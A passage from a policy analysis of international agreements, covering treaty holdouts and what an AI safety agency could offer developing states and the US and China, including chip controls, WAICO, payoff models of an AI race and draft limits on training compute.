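Short treaties can still be useful against a holdout. In the model in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016), members sign a long treaty if every state they expected to join has done so. If one state stays out, they sign a short treaty and wait for it to join. Meanwhile they invest less in clean technology and pollute more, which hurts the holdout too. A long treaty without the holdout would let it benefit from the others' investments for decades.

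This threat can sustain agreements with far more than the three members that the simplest model allows. Suppose governments value the next period 10% less than the present one. By Harstad's formula, an agreement can then have up to 21 members if the cost of clean technology rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy, nine if it rises 1.2 times as steeply, and four if it rises twice as steeply. The members must also prefer to wait, and in a very large agreement, one missing state may not be worth waiting for. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add that if some clean technology is cheap and quick to build, members underinvest too little for waiting to do the holdout much harm, and large agreements are no longer possible.

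### Turkey and the Paris Agreement

Turkey signed the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change in April 2016 but did not ratify it for more than five years. The UN's 1992 climate convention lists Turkey as an industrialized country, but Turkey wanted to count as a developing one, which would entitle it to money and technology. In July 2021 it blamed its "unfair status" for the delay, according to the G20's *A Statement of the Presidency on the Republic of Turkey's Position* (2021). It also formally asked the convention's members to take it off the list at their Glasgow summit that November, according to the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2021).

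On September 21, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the UN General Assembly that he would send the agreement to parliament, which approved it unanimously on October 6. Turkey declared that it would carry out the agreement "as a developing country", and only if this did not prejudice its right to economic and social development, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021).

A week later, Spicer and Irish reported in *Turkey set to receive 3.1 bln euro loans* (2021) that the World Bank would lend Turkey 2 billion euros, France up to 1 billion and Germany just over 200 million. An anonymous source said that the parties had already agreed on the amounts and that "it's because of this that Turkey ratified". Nobody had yet signed the memorandum. According to Gumrukcu and Butler, Erdoğan announced on October 27 that Turkey had signed it and put the total at $3.157 billion, of which up to $66.5 million would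 be grants.

The World Bank's *Towards a Greener and More Resilient Türkiye* also gives the amounts in dollars: $3.2 billion in total, including a proposed $2 billion from the Bank over two years, so the earlier euro figures were probably dollars. Duvar English's *$3 billion loan behind Erdoğan’s new support for Paris Climate Agreement* relayed a report of $3 billion a year, but later accounts describe a single package of about that size.

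About 98% of the package was loans that Turkey has to repay, so it was worth much less than $3.2 billion as an inducement. If the loans lowered Turkey's interest rate by three percentage points for ten years, Turkey would save about $93 million a year, which has a present value of roughly $700 million at a 5% discount rate.

Turkey did not get the new status it asked for. A month after ratification, its chief negotiator was still disputing the categories in Glasgow, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey criticizes categorization of countries at climate talks*.

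The loans probably help explain why Turkey ratified that October, but Turkey also had other reasons. Wildfires and floods had killed dozens of people that summer. The EU, which buys over 40% of Turkey's exports, was planning to charge for the carbon emitted in making some imports. Joining also required little of Turkey, because the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Turkey had little leverage as a holdout, because the agreement had been in force since 2016 and 191 states had already joined. This may be why it settled for loans without the change of status.

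### The option to make nuclear fuel

A state can also hold out by refusing to give up an activity that worries others. As a condition of nuclear cooperation, the United States has asked several partners to promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both under inspection, so the United States has to offer something in return. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) reports that the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted this condition but that the United States had difficulty persuading Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. These countries can turn to other suppliers, such as France and Russia, that don't insist on the promise. The United States also doesn't want to damage its alliances by punishing those that refuse.

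Holding out seems to have worked for Saudi Arabia, whose 2026 agreement with the United States could open the way to enrichment. The Emirates accepted the stricter terms in 2009, but their agreement lets them ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another country in the Middle East better terms.

Volpe argues that the United States should buy out such programs with political, economic and military help before a country has built anything. A plan on paper is easy to give up, while a working plant has cost a lot of money and employs people who will defend it. Volpe therefore thinks the approach could work for Saudi Arabia or Jordan, but probably not for Japan or South Korea, which have mature nuclear industries.

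But any government can announce a plan for an enrichment plant, and at that stage a buyer can't easily tell whether the plan is serious or a bluff. Volpe acknowledges a high risk of moral hazard, since paying states to give up the technology gives other states a reason to start pursuing it. Volpe also expects many developing countries to resist a legally binding promise.

### Defenses against holdouts

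The most direct defense is to avoid depending on any single state. If an agreement needs two states and three similar ones are available, a state that asks for 20 may lose its place to one that will accept 6. Treaty drafters can create this competition by setting the entry-into-force threshold somewhat below full membership. But a lower threshold also makes free riding safer, and it does not help if one particular state is irreplaceable.

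Harstad (2006), in *Flexible Integration*, studies this problem in clubs such as the European Union and recommends two thresholds on the number of participants. A group of members may go ahead only if it reaches the first threshold. Every member must take part once the group passes the second, so the last few can't hold out for payment. The second rule requires an organization that can bind its members, and a new treaty can't bind a state that hasn't joined.

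A published formula for payments also leaves less to bargain over, especially if it uses past figures that no state can change. But a formula can't match what every state needs. Suppose three states need payments of 5, 10 and 20 to join, and each is worth 30 to the members. If the members knew this, they could bring in all three for 35. A flat payment of 20 would bring in all three at a cost of 60. A flat payment of 10 would cost only 20 in total but lose the third state. The formula also has to apply without exceptions, because once one state gets more, others will expect the same.

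Promising early members any better terms that a latecomer receives makes exceptions expensive. If ten states have already joined for 5 each, paying an eleventh 20 would also mean paying the first ten another 150, for a total of 170. The members can then credibly refuse, and early joiners needn't worry that they settled for too little. But the members would also have to turn away a state that really needs 20 to join, even though its entry is worth 30.

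Members can also offer less each year that a state waits, as the Montreal Protocol did with its grace period. This is harder to do with money. If the offer falls from 12 to 10 after a year, the holdout's entry is still worth 30, so the members will be tempted to raise the offer again. They could make the lower offer more believable by putting the money in a fund that returns any unspent money to the donors on a fixed date. But this would also penalize a government that wanted to join and was waiting for a slow parliament.

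Members can also start without the holdout if the agreement would still be useful. That puts pressure on the holdout if the benefit is a club good. If it is a public good, each new member makes staying outside more attractive, and the holdout may need a larger payment to join later.

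## What an AI agency could offer developing states

An AI agency could start work without any particular developing state, so few of them could hold out for concessions as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. The agency would still want nearly all of them as members, because a single non-member could host every developer that wanted to avoid the rules.

### What these states lack and what they would give up

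Many poorer countries lack the computers, internet access and mobile coverage that people need to use AI, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. These countries also risk depending on foreign systems they have no say in designing, and automation could take away work they now attract because their wages are low.

The agency would ask developing states to adopt safety rules, let inspectors into their data centers and refuse to host developers evading the rules elsewhere. The first two would be a small burden for a state without large data centers, although some governments may fear the rules would hold back an AI industry they hope to build.

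Turning developers away could cost a state much more, and the cost rises as other states join the agreement. Suppose developers who want to avoid the rules would invest a total of $120 million a year in states outside it. If there are 12 such states, each can expect about $10 million a year, but if only one is left, it can expect the full $120 million. The last state to join would therefore need the largest payment, unless the members could stop chips from reaching it.

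### Six possible offers

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three forms: sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. An agency could also offer votes and longer deadlines.

| Offer | Main cost to the giver | Can the agency withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: chips | Purchase price | Future deliveries only | Yes, in large numbers |
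| Compute: cloud services | Running costs | Yes, at once | Less, because the provider can monitor use |
| Models: online access | Running costs | Yes, at once | Less, for the same reason |
| Models: downloadable copies | Lost sales and control | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| Training and testing expertise | Staff time | Future help only | Very little |
| Money | Public funds or company profits | Yes, if paid in installments | Not directly |
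| Longer deadlines | More time at risk | With difficulty | Yes, if they cover hosting |
| Votes | Some control of the agency | By suspending them | No |

An AI agency could offer developing states computing chips. If a chip costs $40,000 to buy and install, a thousand would cost $40 million. That many could run AI for a small country's public services, but developers have trained advanced models on clusters of 100,000 or more, so a modest delivery would not turn the recipient into a rival. The recipient might still be able to use the chips to strip the safeguards from a published model, or could resell them to a buyer whom export controls were meant to stop.

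If the state broke the rules, it would keep its chips, but they would soon be out of date. The agency could cut off cloud services the same day. This makes cloud services safer for the agency to offer but less attractive to the state. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits may be more vulnerable after losing them than it was before it received them. As with payments for disarmament, even a modest doubt about whether the service will continue makes the service worth much less. The agency could reduce the doubt by requiring notice and an independent ruling before anyone cuts off a member. The regional pools of chips that participants proposed in Barbados would also help, since no single foreign supplier could switch them off.

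**Access to models.** A company that provides a model online can refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account, but it can do neither once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it. If the model is capable enough to help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, publishing its weights is like teaching someone to make plutonium.

The case for sharing defensive tools is stronger because the giver benefits too. AI that detects an outbreak early or blocks a cyberattack also protects neighboring countries. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. But a system that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so the agency would probably have to share the fixes but not the system.

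**Training and testing expertise.** A regulator can't enforce rules on advanced AI if none of its staff know how to test a model. Training them is cheap, and the agency gains a member that can carry out its obligations. The training resembles the IAEA's technical cooperation program but is more closely tied to the rules. The agency can't take the knowledge back from a state that cheats, and well-trained staff may leave for better jobs abroad, as Yugoslavia's nuclear scientists did.

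An agency could pay members from a common fund, financed by governments or by a share of AI companies' profits. The ozone fund's rule of paying the incremental cost would work well for a new inspection office. It would not work for the investment a state loses by turning developers away, because auditors could not verify the value of data centers that were never built. The Cali Fund's experience suggests that voluntary contributions from companies would fail, so governments would have to require companies to pay.

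**Longer deadlines.** A poor state might reasonably need several years to set up a regulator. But if the ban on hosting were delayed too, developers would know where they could move in the meantime. Refrigerant production moved to countries with later deadlines, and an AI developer that rents computing power could move much faster than a chemical plant. The ban should therefore bind every member from the start.

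**Votes.** At the launch of a new AI organization in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Giving developing states votes would cost no money, but the states that build advanced AI would give up some control over rules that mainly bind them. Requiring separate majorities of AI powers and other members, as the ozone fund does with its two groups, would protect both sides. It could also slow the tightening of rules, which is a bigger drawback for AI than for refrigerants.

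### When sharing is worth nothing, or does harm

Dennis and colleagues consider five objections to benefit sharing: it may be redundant, impossible to agree on, dangerous, in conflict with the leading states' other goals, or a tool of coercion.

The most damaging objection to using AI as an inducement is that an offer brings a state into an agreement only if the state can't get the same thing outside it, and software spreads easily. In January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states. Developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose online access to the best model is worth 10 to a country, and a free downloadable model is worth 8. If the agency offers online access to the best model, its offer adds only 2. If the country could buy the same access at an affordable price, the offer adds only the money it saves.

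An offer of model access becomes more valuable if companies or governments keep the strongest models off the open market. But they would do so mainly because those models are dangerous, which is also the best reason not to share them. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem with enrichment technology. Hardware, electricity and trained staff are a better basis for an inducement, because a free model is of little use to a ministry that cannot run it.

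The leading states' other goals also limit what they will share. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to help enforce the restrictions. It will not want an agency to send chips to places from which they might reach China. Competing interests could also prevent agreement on who pays.

Whether the offer is coercive is harder to judge, because the agency has to attach some conditions or its offer is just aid. Requiring a state to allow safety inspections relates to the purpose of the agreement, while requiring it to buy only one company's cloud services, or never to develop a competing model, mostly serves the supplier. If the agency set only conditions related to the agreement's purpose, it would have less leverage, but states would find membership easier to accept.

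*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the redistribution of economic gains, the transfer of technology and skills, and measures to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. Those measures limit which technology and skills an agency can transfer, so most of what it can safely give to everyone is money, training and supervised access.

### Three ways to make the benefits conditional

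In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed *Chips for Peace*, an update of Atoms for Peace that the United States and its allies would lead. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and act together to keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Dennis and colleagues describe it as an alliance that would also keep high-risk models from spreading to non-members. This restriction avoids the mistake early nuclear suppliers made when they sold to non-members, but a member could still use what it received to prepare to leave.

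Robert Trager and colleagues propose, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), that an international organization certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. It would set standards, audit each state's regulation and certify the states that met the standards. Because it would audit states' regulation, its inspectors would not need access to every company. International bodies already audit how well states regulate aviation and police money laundering. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips and other specialized inputs to those jurisdictions.

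If a state lets a developer train a powerful model without oversight, and the auditors find that the state's regulator never checked the developer, the state loses its certificate. Customers in member states can then no longer buy the developer's products, which makes the state much less useful to developers trying to avoid oversight. It is hard to decide which goods the ban should cover. A broad rule could cover clothes from a factory that uses AI to plan its shifts, shutting out a poor country's main export because of a failure in an unrelated industry. A narrow rule would be fairer but would give a state with few AI exports less to lose. Either way, the threat depends on enough large markets taking part.

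*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2025) proposes that an international AI agency check national regulation, and that a separate Secure Chips Agreement bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and governments already control their export.

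Selling advanced chips only to members rewards a state only if it could not already buy them freely. Suppose the chips are worth 10 to a state and the agreement's rules reduce that benefit by 3. A state that could not get chips before gains 7 by joining. A state that could already buy them freely falls from 10 to 7 if it joins and to 0 if it stays out. It will join, but it may resent the agreement, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty resented the later controls on nuclear exports. Adding training or money worth more than 3 would leave it better off than before. The ban on sales to non-members would weaken if an outside supplier offered chips that were nearly as good, so China's participation is important.

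### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China already has its own organization for developing states to join. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia.

Eight more signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) put the total at 38 by August 19. China's Foreign Ministry still counted 38 founding members on November 9, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The early rush seems to have ended, unless the ministry counts later members separately.

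Signing is also only the first step. China became the first signatory to ratify when its legislature voted to do so on November 6, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

WAICO requires very little of its members. Its functions include harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It is also meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Joining does not affect a state's dealings with third parties or put "unnecessary" limits on its AI development, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The agreement covers only civilian uses. WAICO is therefore a forum for cooperation, not an agency that inspects data centers.

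WAICO gives each member one vote on its governing council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority, according to Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). China can't block a decision alone under that rule, but it hosts the headquarters and has far more technology to share than most other members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* leaves open whether members will shape the standards together or in practice adopt Chinese ones.

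Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the other 37 signatories shared these equally, each would get about 27 a year. But Xi made the offer to developing countries in general, so it gives them little reason to join. China also promised cooperation centers for groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. Bilal Habib Qazi, a researcher in Islamabad writing in Asia Times (2026), thinks the offer meets a real need but that China has yet to show it will deliver on the promised scale.

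These benefits are small, but joining also requires little of members, and a government may value good relations with Beijing more than the training. WAICO's growth is therefore weak evidence that developing states would accept safety rules in exchange for AI.

The first 37 signatories did not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU member. India's absence stands out because it is a large developing country and many of its BRICS partners joined. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests security concerns and India's ties with other powers as possible reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over the rules. India also has its own AI industry, so 27 training places a year would do little to persuade it to join.

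### American packages for export

The United States mainly offers products for sale. In his July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, President Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can support them with diplomacy, loans and guarantees, and sellers must follow export controls. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from adversaries.

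For a country that can pay, this is worth far more than a few training places. In May 2025, for example, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A poor country can't finance anything like that, even with a cheaper loan. The United States has also offered some aid through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which in 2024 pledged $100 million for skills and access. That would come to less than $1 million for each developing country.

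Neither sponsor's offer includes the conditions a safety agency would need. American conditions mostly protect chips and technology from rivals, and a state can meet them without regulating how anyone trains a model. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its low-cost, open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

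### What two sponsors do to the price of membership

In August 2026 the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to ChinaTechNews.com. If the United States instead wanted these countries to accept safety rules, forcing them to choose a camp could make their agreement more expensive to obtain.

Suppose the rules cost a state 6, and China offers it benefits worth 4 without any rules. If the state can accept both offers, it gets the 4 either way, and the United States needs to pay only 6. If it has to choose, the American offer must also make up for the lost 4, so the United States must pay 10.

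An exclusive offer can still work as a threat. If American companies already sell the state chips worth 15 more to it than any substitute, it won't risk losing them for a Chinese offer worth 4. The threat has no force against a state that already can't buy American technology. Of the seven countries where ChatGPT was unavailable in January 2025, five (Belarus, China, Iran, Russia and Venezuela) have signed the WAICO agreement. And if the United States carries out the threat against a state aligned with neither side, that state will probably buy from China for years.

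The rivalry helps developing states bargain, and it makes coercion harder because they can turn to the other supplier. But a sponsor can also compete by dropping the rules. Suppose a state's failure to regulate AI would cause 20 units of damage worldwide, 5 of them to the sponsor. Paying the state to accept the rules costs 6, so the sponsor saves 1 by not requiring them, though the world loses 14. Soviet offers of nuclear help in the 1950s sometimes undercut American terms in this way.

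Nuclear suppliers, including both superpowers, later agreed on common export conditions. If China and the United States required the same safety rules from every buyer of their chips and models, a state could no longer avoid the rules by changing suppliers. The two countries could still compete on price, training and financing, so developing states would keep most of the benefit of having two sponsors.

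## What an AI agency could offer rival AI powers

The United States and China can hardly demand safety rules from every buyer of their chips and models if they refuse to accept limits themselves. Money would do little to persuade either of them. Each fears that the other will overtake it, but American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026). The leader gives up a likely victory by joining an agreement, so it wants something in return. The follower gains from almost any agreement that stops the leader, but it needs proof that the leader has stopped and some prospect of not staying second forever.

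### What the leader gives up

Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race to the most powerful AI is worth 2, losing it is worth 0.2, and a catastrophe that ruins both sides is worth 0. If *d* is the risk of catastrophe and *p* is a state's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, racing is worth

(1 − *d*) × [2*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)]

If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth about 1.31 to the leader and 0.45 to the follower. The equal agreement is worth 1 to each, so the leader would lose 0.31 by accepting it and the follower would gain 0.55. The follower could give the leader 0.31 to cover that loss and still gain 0.24.

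| Risk of catastrophe | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the follower | Leader needs | Follower can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 1.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 0.34 | Nothing | 0.66 |

Above a risk of about 39%, the leader needs nothing. Below about 9%, the follower can't afford what the leader needs.

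The two sides also have to agree on who is ahead. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each values racing at about 1.17 and expects a payment of 0.17 from the other, so there is no deal.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, analyze the decision to enter a treaty in a similar way. Their report is about AI chips with a built-in security processor that can prove how someone has used the chip or enforce rules on its use. They treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which makes racing slightly less attractive. They conclude that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join a treaty, and that if it wouldn't, a state behind it in the race could offer it concessions.

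The paper's illustrative figures don't quite support its first conclusion. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to such a state, so it would stay out of the agreement. It would join only if the risk were above about 17%. The paper also puts the risk above which no state would race, whatever its odds of winning, at 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67% in this case. Its inequality actually gives 1 minus that figure, or 33%, which is more favorable to an agreement.

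Concessions to the leader give the follower more reason to cheat after both sides have joined. Under the equal agreement in the first example, the follower would cheat only if secret development gave it more than a 58% chance of winning. Once it has given up 0.31, a 37% chance is enough. An agreement that uses the follower's concessions to bring in the leader therefore needs better inspections.

The payment may also be built into the limits. An agreement that freezes both sides where they are might be worth 1.35 to the leader and 0.65 to the follower. Both would do better than by racing, without either having to pay the other. But China already accuses the United States of seeking an AI monopoly and would probably see a permanent freeze as confirmation.

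### What each side could offer

| Offer | Main giver | Does it strengthen the rival's AI? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint that can be checked | Both | No, but inspectors may learn secrets | Yes, by resuming development |
| Relief from chip controls | United States | Yes, directly | Future sales only |
| Stake in a joint laboratory | Mainly the United States | Yes, by spreading know-how | Not the know-how |
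| Seats and vetoes | Both | No | Only by leaving or renegotiating |
| Market access | Both | Very little | Yes |
| Supply of minerals | China | A little, through chip production | Yes |
| An end to distillation | China | No, it protects the leader's advantage | Yes, perhaps secretly |

**Restraint** is the only one of these offers that directly addresses the fear of falling behind. Ukraine's assurances show that a promise of restraint gives little protection when nobody will enforce it, but if one AI power cheats, the other can respond by resuming the race. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep the cheater's odds close to even. However, if inspectors only watch how each side uses its chips, both sides still have huge data centers that they could turn to dangerous projects overnight. Chips that enforce the rules themselves make cheating harder, but a state that gets around them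 gains a larger advantage because its rival's chips are still restricted.

Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of devices from the factory. If they examined one device in every thousand, and 1,000 of the devices produced were compromised, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

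**Relief from chip controls** would help Chinese developers immediately, and the United States could not recall chips it had already sold. Suppose better chips for the follower cut the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 60%. The value of racing to the leader would then fall from 1.31 to 1.02. The leader would need almost no compensation to join an equal agreement, but only because it had already given away most of its advantage. If the agreement later collapsed, the leader would be 0.29 worse off than if it had kept its controls.

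In the example, the follower should be paying the leader, but chip relief would pay the follower. It makes more sense as compensation for an unequal agreement. If the limits would keep China in second place, the United States could sell it chips for permitted uses in data centers that inspectors monitor. China could still expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Chips that stop working without a renewed license would solve this problem, but China is unlikely to depend on chips that Washington can switch off. It might accept them if it had a say in renewing the licenses.

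**A joint laboratory** would let both powers share in the most advanced AI, which nobody else could build. Scholefield and colleagues describe three such plans. Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would do safety research and develop any model that needs more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium would set the threshold at 10²⁴. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead base the threshold on how much risk a model poses.

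Unlike most other offers, a joint laboratory could increase the total value of an agreement. If it made membership worth 1.35 to each side instead of 1, the leader in the example would join without any concession. But American staff would have to work alongside Chinese scientists, who could take home what they learned. The state hosting the laboratory could also seize its computers and models. The United States has little reason to take these risks while it believes it can win alone. Joint research on testing models would be a safer start because it would reveal much less about how to build them.

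**Seats and vetoes** cost nothing, but badly designed vetoes can be dangerous. In one version of Aarne and Petrie's scheme, several governments approve the rules loaded onto every AI chip, and the rules expire unless the governments renew them. If renewal needs every government's approval, any one of them could threaten to shut down the chips to extract concessions. If one government's approval is enough, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly renew the old ones for its own data centers. A deadlock would be less harmful if chips with expired rules fell back on a basic set that allows ordinary uses but blocks advanced research, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of such research indefinitely.

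**Market access** is easy to withdraw and barely affects the AI race, but it may be too small an incentive to matter. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. A cut of ten percentage points would save importers in each country about $3 billion a year. Both governments also want these cuts for their own sake, so an AI agreement would have to offer more.

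**Minerals** give China more leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. In late 2025, China suspended new restrictions on rare earth exports for a year, and in return the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China could offer a steady supply as part of its payment to the United States, as the leader in AI, and stop shipments if the United States broke the agreement. This offer will lose value as other countries open mines and refineries.

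**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, which lets a follower copy some of the leader's progress cheaply. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. A Chinese promise to stop would help compensate the United States by protecting its lead, but compliance would be hard to check because a developer can collect outputs through other people's accounts. If the United States instead agreed to tolerate distillation, it could not take back what Chinese models had learned.

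### The draft superintelligence agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group, published a draft agreement in 2025 that depends almost entirely on mutual restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Companies already train models above the proposed limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow.

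Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners used them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in five years would match one that uses 243 times as much computation today.

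The institute acknowledges that the agreement would cede the American lead, could expose sensitive information to inspectors and would hurt industry. It offers the United States no separate payment in return. It argues that racing is too dangerous for everyone, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments.

In the race example, a 10% risk of catastrophe isn't enough to make the leader prefer an equal agreement to racing, because the leader needs 0.48 to join. But catastrophe scores 0 in that example, only slightly worse than losing. If the leader instead scores extinction at about −5, a 10% risk makes the equal agreement better than racing. So a government that rejects the draft may accept the institute's estimate of the risk but disagree about how much worse extinction is than losing to China.

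The institute wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. It proposed starting with transparency measures and adding limits as concern grows. A halt could last for decades, which is a lot to ask of a leader that expects to win within a few years.

### A five-year agreement with a way out

Finke proposes a shorter commitment, based on a similar cap on training. The limits would last five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end the agreement. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as an outsider catching up. Finke chose four months because the quickest construction of a large AI data center took that long. In a study of 86 international agreements, 72% had longer notice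 periods.

A withdrawal clause makes joining less risky, so it works as an inducement for both sides. But each side also gains less from the other's restraint if that restraint can end in four months. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause, and China would have reason to expect the same if American leaders decided they could win.

The fixed term could also favor the leader, which could refuse an extension and start racing again. Finke warns that developers might spend the last months preparing to race again. But five years gives the follower time to build better chips. If the leader's chance of winning fell from 80% to 60% in that time, the leader would lose as much as if it had sold the follower the chips.

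One possible condition for relaxing the limits is a global AI development project, a form of joint laboratory. Finke thinks such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any single member. If the agreement named a state that had to take part, that state could become a pivotal holdout by staying out of the project, which would keep the limits in force.

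### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents, but have not announced any limits on how powerful AI can become.

At the White House in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A country leading in AI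 would reason this way if it thought the risk was low or its chance of winning very high.

China puts more emphasis on cooperation. In its account of the September talks, China said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for wider cooperation on trade and technology (凤凰网 2026, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*). This fits a follower's interests, since cooperation might slow the leader or lead it to loosen its chip controls. China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it doesn't limit how anyone trains a model.

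Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting in November that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful and fairly safe for both. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Without inspections, neither can tell whether the other is keeping it. The pledge also leaves both free to build more powerful models.

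Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centers, and officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting chips to China. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their users. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements.

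Closing these gaps makes relief from the controls more valuable as an inducement, because China has less reason to bargain for chips it can already rent. But the controls also give China more reason to develop its own chips, and permission to buy American ones is a weak inducement if China doesn't want them. The most advanced American chip that China can buy under license is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it built up its own industry, though he thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

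The Trump administration has also let its wider relationship with China influence chip policy. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Officials from the two countries discussed trade and AI together in September, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). This could lead to an agreement that links the two issues, but if the United States uses chip concessions to keep a trade truce, it will have fewer left to exchange for limits on AI.

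Congress may also restrict what a president can offer. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and one Senate proposal would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China. If such a law passed, China would have to consider whether Congress would honor a president's promise.

### Britain, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

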